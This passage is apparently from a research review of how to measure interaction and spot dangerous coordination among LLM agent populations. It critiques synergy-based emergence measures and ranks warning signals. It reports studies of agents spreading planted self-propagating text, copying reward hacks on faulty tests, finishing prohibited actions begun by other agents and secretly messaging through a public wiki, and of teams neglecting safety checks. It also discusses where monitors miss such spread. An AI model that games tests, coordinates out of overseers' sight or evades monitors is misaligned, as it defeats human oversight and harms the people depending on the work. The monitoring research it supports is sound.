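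Whether the agents in the game interact depends on how we treat the feedback. An agent's next guess depends only on its instructions, its own earlier guesses and the feedback, so someone who knows all of these can't predict it any better by also knowing another agent's guess. If we treat the feedback as a shared circumstance, like the weather, the agents don't interact.

But the agents' own guesses produce the shared feedback, which is the only way they can affect each other. With a target of 55 and ten guesses of 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If an experimenter changes one guess to 11, the total becomes 56, and the other nine agents learn that it was too high. They will probably guess lower in the next round. Changing the guess to 9 would have no such effect, because a total of 54 is still too low.

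A control run could separate the effect of this feedback loop from the effect of receiving the same signal. Ten agents would play with feedback recorded from another group's game, so their guesses couldn't change it. If they showed as much synergy as a normal group, the common signal would be enough to explain the score. Riedl's comparison with simple binary-search players removes some of the effect of common feedback, but the language models' guesses still change the feedback they receive.

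### Nineteen definitions and no agreement

The three equations for unique, redundant and synergistic information contain four unknowns, so for many systems they have more than one solution. Researchers have to add a definition of redundancy to select one. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. They also collect proofs that some of the properties researchers want can't all hold at once.

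The disagreement is easiest to see when the outcome is a copy of two independent random source bits. Each source gives 1 bit of information about the outcome, and together they give 2. Intuitively, each contributes 1 unique bit, but 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy also satisfy the equations. The dit software package's documentation, *Partial Information Decomposition*, shows that the original definition of redundancy, I_min, gives this second answer, because I_min compares only how much each source reveals, not whether they reveal the same thing.

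Riedl's pairwise score has the same form as this example, because its outcome is the two agents' joint next state. Suppose two agents never affect each other, but each tends to stay high or low for several rounds. Each agent's current state then helps predict its own next state but not the other's. Liardi and colleagues argue that most of this information should count as unique, while I_min would count much of it as synergy. Riedl used I_min and checked the results with another definition, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources each give about the outcome. Under that definition, the share of groups with significant synergy fell from about 32% to 20%. This check has limited value because the second definition can also count unique information as synergy.

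Only one of the two time shuffles would expose this false synergy. Shifting each agent's sequence separately would preserve that agent's persistence, so the shuffled score would be about as high as the real one. Reordering rounds for all agents together would destroy much of the persistence, so the real score would exceed the baseline and two agents that ignore each other would appear synergistic. If Riedl used the appendix's version, some of the pairwise synergy in the plain and persona groups may be false in this way.

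### Short games and coarse categories

Small samples make mutual information look larger than it is, because chance patterns resemble dependence. Two agents with two states each have four joint states in one round and four in the next. If both guess at random, the expected excess is roughly

9 / (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the number of transitions from one round to the next. With 15 transitions, that is 0.43 bits of predictive information from agents that predict nothing. The whole-minus-parts score has the opposite problem. Each of its terms has an excess of about 0.05 bits at this length, but the formula adds one term and subtracts ten, which lowers the score by about 0.43 bits. Riedl smoothed the counts and subtracted the shuffled baseline to reduce these errors.

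Using only two categories also reduces the bias, but it discards most of the information about what the agents did. A guess slightly above the dividing line counts the same as one far above it. With three categories, the conclusions about pairwise synergy depended heavily on the baseline. When Riedl removed steady time trends, the plain and persona groups had significant synergy and the groups that thought about others did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead removed what simple binary-search players would do, only the groups that thought about others had significant synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second baseline stricter and more relevant, which is reasonable.

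### From numbers to open text

The whole-minus-parts and triplet scores also require a variable that describes the group. In the game, the error is an obvious choice, and Riedl also tried a statistical summary of the guesses. A forum has no target from which to measure an error. Researchers could use the number of posts, the mix of topics or the spread of a link, but each might give a different answer.

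Open text is harder still because researchers first have to turn each agent's writing into a small number of states. Coding posts into nine topics gives a pair of agents 81 joint states. Predicting their next joint state from the current one requires a table with 6,561 cells, but the average author in Li and colleagues' Moltbook data wrote fewer than eight posts. Agents on a forum also don't act in rounds, and many leave before the data end.

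Adding more sources makes the problem worse. A full decomposition has 18 parts for three sources, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and over 7.8 million for six. Researchers can study pairs or triplets instead, as Riedl did, but they may miss information that only a larger combination carries.

### Should claims of emergence rest on this method?

Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Researchers use "synergy" for anything from a team beating its best member to parts of a neural network working together, so their claims are hard to compare. Riedl and Rosas answer the objection that simpler measures would do by arguing that mutual information alone doesn't separate redundancy from synergy. They accept that researchers may use other measures, and see information decomposition mainly as a way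 to explain what those measures capture.

They also accept many of the objections to treating any one score as decisive. The theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to define redundancy. Researchers should therefore report these choices and test alternatives, including a redundancy measure from a different family. Riedl's original check did not meet that standard. Their argument isn't independent support for the experiment, because Riedl designed the experiment and Rosas helped develop the theory behind it.

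Riedl and Rosas also warn that joint patterns in behaviour don't reveal the mechanism behind them. Rebbin (2025) similarly cautions against confusing the properties of a statistical model with those of the system it describes. The coins in different cities are a simple example, since they have a full bit of synergy but no contact. Random assignment provides stronger evidence because it can show that an instruction changed the scores, though not that the agents adapted to each other.

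Synergy may be a useful definition of emergence, but it is too narrow a test of interaction. If nine agents copy whatever the tenth does, their behaviour depends completely on the tenth. Once all ten are doing the same thing, each carries the same information, so the group has redundancy but no synergy.

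## Which measures could warn of dangerous coordination

A group in which nine agents copy a tenth has no synergy, but it can still do harm if the tenth has found a way to cheat. Which measures are useful as warnings depends on the danger, and there are three main ones:

- Spread: a harmful practice passes from one agent to another.
- Joint action: agents work together towards a goal that nobody authorised.
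- Identical failure: agents that have never met make the same mistake because they share a model or instructions.

Spread and joint action require interaction, but agents can fail identically without it, so a population that scores zero on every measure of interaction can still fail all at once. Experiments with teams have found that agents can also do harm by coordinating too little.

### How a practice spreads without replies

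Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of new cases that each case causes. For an agent that posts one message about a practice,

R = readers per message × chance that a reader adopts the practice

If 50 agents read the message and each has a 3% chance of adopting the practice, R is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5. If every adopter then posts a message that reaches 50 new readers, the first agent leads to 1.5 new adopters on average, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth round adds about 58. No agent has to reply to another, so reciprocity can be zero. Since 97% of readers ignore the message, an influence test that averages over all readers would show almost no effect.

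With 30 readers per message, R would be 0.9, and one adopter would lead to an average of only ten adopters in total, including itself. R reaches 1 when the number of readers per message equals one divided by the chance of adoption, which is about 33 readers in this example. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for ideas that agents pass on to each other. R is only an average, so even when it is 1.5, a practice that starts with one agent dies out about 41% of the time. Seeing one practice die out is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

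*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how long an agent keeps passing the practice on. If operators correct affected agents in half the time, R falls by half, here from 1.5 to 0.75. The paper treats the first appearance of a practice as a separate problem. If agents invent a harmful shortcut in one of every 10,000 decisions on average, a population that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of inventing at least one.

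An agent that rarely starts a harmful action on its own may still readily carry out one that another agent has set up. Wu and colleagues tested models on 20 simulated workplace tasks. The models took a prohibited action 0–5% of the time on normal tasks, but 40–95% of the time when they took over from an agent that was about to take it. The researchers used a deliberately modified model to produce the earlier agent's work, so the result shows how susceptible the models are, not how often such cases arise naturally. Even so, testing agents one at a time on ordinary tasks can miss most of the risk.

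*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimates R directly. In the study, personal assistants never messaged each other and only read documents that their simulated users exchanged. The researchers planted text designed to spread. In populations of 30, each assistant affected early on passed the text to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. These values may be much higher than for practices that arise by accident, because the researchers had optimised the text for each model, in one case through about 4,000 trials.

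Agents also varied widely around the average. Among affected assistants, 53% passed the text to nobody, while the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. In a separate count of a single run, one document accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. It may therefore be more useful to watch the agents that are most widely read than those that write the most messages.

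A monitor that searches for a practice's original wording can miss the practice as it spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents and found that some ideas kept spreading just as well after their content had changed. They also found that harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune.

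### Cheating in teams and networks

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence that a harmful practice can spread among ordinary agents. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. He told them not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. When agents running the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, worked alone, 7% cheated.

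Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The teams appear to have built up these records themselves, so part of the gap may come from some problems being easier to cheat on than others. On an easier problem, an agent is more likely to cheat and also more likely to have a teammate that already has.

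Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the record. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% on the main model, from 9% to 86% on gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% on gpt-5.6-terra. The effect of contact is still very large, but on the main model it is 52 percentage points rather than 90.

The 44% is high because one sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone with this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The instructions therefore made many agents cheat without any example to copy. If many agents suddenly began cheating because of shared instructions, a monitor could easily mistake this for contagion.

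Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop others from copying it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents evidently took a working method from the cheat as well as a signal of approval.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

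Contact with a cheater can't explain all of this. In the first round, 11% of a network's 191 ordinary agents is about 21, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 agents must have cheated without seeing a cheat. A separate experiment suggests a reason. In it, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. The type of problem also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem in the networks cheated. The contrast between 44% and 2% is therefore good evidence of where cheating clusters, but the experiments with planted records are better evidence of what causes it.

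The 44% is also not the adoption rate in the formula for R, because an exposed agent may have had several cheating neighbours. To estimate R, a researcher would need to know how many cheats each agent had read and how many other agents later read that agent's own cheats.

Susceptibility varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents based on small open models induced cheating in stronger closed models. Vaid notes that in that study an earlier Claude model copied far more often than GPT-5.5. A model's good result in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

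### Coordination through shared pages

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a neglected public wiki to leave each other messages, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. Agents can coordinate through shared pages in ways that reply counts miss. If ten agents take turns reading a page and adding a line, a network of their replies has no links. A log of their visits would show 45 pairs in which one agent could have learned from the other.

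Such a log would still overstate how much the agents interacted. Agents may reach the same page because they had the same task or found it independently, and an agent may read a line without acting on it. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish the paths agents could use to communicate from the contacts they actually use.

Operators want contact between agents they have assigned to the same team. Eight coding agents that exchange notes about a shared program are doing their job, but notes exchanged between agents taking separate tests would be a reason to investigate. A monitor therefore needs a record of which agents are supposed to work together. Without one, most of its alarms would probably be about the best-organised legitimate teams.

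Even unexpected contact doesn't establish that agents are acting jointly. An operator that controls what its agents read could test for joint action by replaying the task in a closed environment and withholding the shared page from a random half of the runs. If the agents divide up the work only when they can read the page, the page is helping them coordinate. Synergy scores might help find complementary roles in groups that exchange no messages, but Riedl tested them on a guessing game, not on agents with a harmful plan.

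### When separate agents fail together

Agents that have had no contact can still fail on the same inputs. Suppose each of ten agents makes a dangerous error on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, all ten will fail on only one input in 10²⁰, on average. If they share a model that always fails on the same 1% of inputs, all ten will fail on that 1%. Testing each agent separately gives an error rate of 1% in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to give isolated agents the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

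*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates how identical choices can hurt a group. In one experiment, nine agents each chose between two options, A and B, and a group in which all nine chose A achieved six completions. On a model called Sol, giving each agent a different number in its prompt raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 completions. Giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12, so the improvement came from the differences between the agents' inputs.

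The nine agents also saw a shared record, so they weren't strictly isolated. But the record was the same in all three conditions, so it can't explain the difference between them. The remedy also doesn't work for every model. Haiku agents chose A whether or not they had different numbers, so small differences in instructions don't guarantee independent behaviour.

### Harm from too little coordination

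Some teams are dangerous because nobody takes responsibility for the team's work as a whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below a limit. No program could do both, so the researchers looked at which goal the agents sacrificed.

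Teams built programs that caught fewer cases. The share caught fell by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, by about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and by 5 or less with the other two. On a second task, building a news recommender with little misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how much worse a team would do on another.

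The reason seems to have been mostly diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. On the sepsis task, a single agent's average advantage over a team fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. These results only suggest a cause, because those steps were not assigned at random and they explained less of the gap on the recommender task.

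Srinivasan and colleagues added a group chat to some teams and had agents review each other's work in others, but neither change reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. A team with a busy chat would look more social than one with a safety lead, but might well be less safe.

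Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found a related problem among agents that serve different people. They compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. In one of their four settings, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when the agents could message each other and 7% when they couldn't, while a coordinator achieved 64%.

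As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason for the drop. Counting the inactive agents would have revealed this problem, whereas a reply network leaves out any agent that neither sends nor receives a message.

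In another setting, agents scheduled urgent patients at a clinic. With four of the five models, teams that couldn't send messages did as well as or better than teams that could. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messaging and 69.5% with it. The teams without messaging still had a shared calendar and patient notes, which may have been all the communication they needed.

A third setting shows that a message sent to an agent may not be in its context when the agent acts. Agents had to place a group order or booking that respected one person's special request. In 94–99% of the completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context at the time of the order in only 47–67% of runs. Orders respected the request 56–68% of the time when it was in context, compared with 19–36% when it wasn't.

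Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases and stopped agents from completing an order until they had read their messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these reruns respected the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns without this check. The delay in reading therefore caused at least some of the failures, and a log that recorded only who sent what to whom would not show it.

### A ranking by warning value

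No study has compared how well the measures in this ranking warn of dangerous coordination in the same population, so their order in the table is an inference, even where there is good evidence that a measure tracks something dangerous. The measures near the top are closer to the harm.

| Rank | Measure | Danger | Basis for its value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adoption of a known bad practice after reading about it | Spread | Evidence: Vaid's planted records | Someone must first recognise the practice |
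| 2 | Number of readers of each message or page | Spread | Evidence: the most-read agents were the biggest spreaders in *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Most widely read pages are harmless |
| 3 | Inactive agents, unread messages and untested work | Too little coordination | Evidence: Srinivasan and colleagues; Paliskara and colleagues | An inactive agent may have nothing to do |
| 4 | Joint failures of isolated agents | Identical failure | Mostly inference | Test inputs may not include the one that matters |
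| 5 | Contact between agents with no shared assignment | Joint action | Inference from the wiki case | Contact may be accidental |
| 6 | Synergy between agents' actions | Joint action | Inference | Copying produces none |
| 7 | Uptake in replies | Spread, joint action | Inference | Agents can act on a message without answering it |
| 8 | Reciprocity and thread depth | Joint action | Inference | Both can be zero while a practice spreads |

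Reciprocity and thread depth rank low but still have some use. A sudden rise in two-way contact between agents that normally ignore each other might be worth investigating. A high or low level alone is weak evidence either way, because scripted courtesy replies can raise it and agents can coordinate through shared pages instead of replying to each other.

Changes in a measure over time may give earlier warning than any single value. Akkil and colleagues report that their five simulated towns had visibly diverged within the first week of the 15-day run, and they infer that early warning is feasible. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because each town was run only once and the researchers already knew how each run had ended. A proper test would be to choose a warning sign from these runs and use it to predict the outcome of new ones.

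### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good measure will produce mostly false alarms if dangerous coordination is rare. Suppose one group in 1,000 is coordinating dangerously, and a monitor detects 90% of such groups but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 groups, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are true.

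Catching the remaining ten dangerous groups would hardly change the share of alarms that are true, which is 1.8%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%. Adding a second check with the same error rates would raise it from 1.8% to about 24%, but only if the two checks' errors were independent. The errors of two scores calculated from the same reply network probably wouldn't be.

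Published detectors suggest that a 5% false-alarm rate isn't too pessimistic. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier caught every affected memory but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones (17%). The harmless examples resembled instructions, which made the test harder than everyday use, and 24 is a small sample.

Vaid's first automatic detector was right in 78% of the cases it flagged, in an experiment where cheating was fairly common. If 10% of agents had cheated and the detector had caught them all, that precision would imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, only about 3% of the agents it flagged would be cheating in a population where one agent in 1,000 cheats. Vaid later raised the detector's precision to at least 99.4%, but that figure also comes from experiments designed to provoke cheating.

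More of a monitor's alarms will be true if it first narrows down which groups to examine. Suppose it examines only groups that have read a page known to contain a harmful practice, and perhaps one in ten of those groups adopts the practice. With the same 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, two thirds of the alarms would be true. This makes logs of what agents read valuable, even though reading is harmless in itself.

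### What to record

Monitoring requires knowing what was in each agent's context when it acted. This means recording which messages and pages the agent had read, in which version and when, since a page may change after the visit. Sending times aren't enough because messages can go unread, as requests did in *Worse Together*. These records would also let researchers estimate readership and adoption separately, and so calculate R.

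The log also needs to include the agents' actions outside the conversation. In Akkil and colleagues' simulation, it covers tool calls, votes and memory writes as well as dialogue. For a coding team, it should include submitted work and whether a reviewer or automatic test accepted it, because that label strongly affected copying in Vaid's experiments. It should also record who found a problem and what happened to it afterwards, because an agent may mention a fault that every agent then assumes another will fix.

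To tell whether agents behave alike because of contact or because of a shared cause, the monitor has to store each agent's model version, instructions and assigned task. Operators could also keep a few isolated copies running on the same tasks as a control group. If only the connected agents start cheating, contact is the likely cause.

### Quiet populations

Most agents on Moltbook seldom answer each other, and tests there found almost no influence on average. A practice can still spread even if nearly every reader ignores it. The danger may come from one unusually useful trick on one widely read page, which averages that mainly reflect ordinary posts could miss.

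To find evidence that a practice is not spreading, researchers would have to count how many agents have been exposed to it. If each message reaches 50 agents, R stays below 1 only if fewer than 2% of readers adopt the practice. If about 150 independent readers have seen it and none has adopted it, a researcher can be 95% confident that the adoption rate is below 2%. If each message reaches 5,000 agents, the rate has to be below 0.02%, and the same confidence requires about 15,000 independent readers with no adoptions. The result would apply only to that practice and to the models and instructions tested.
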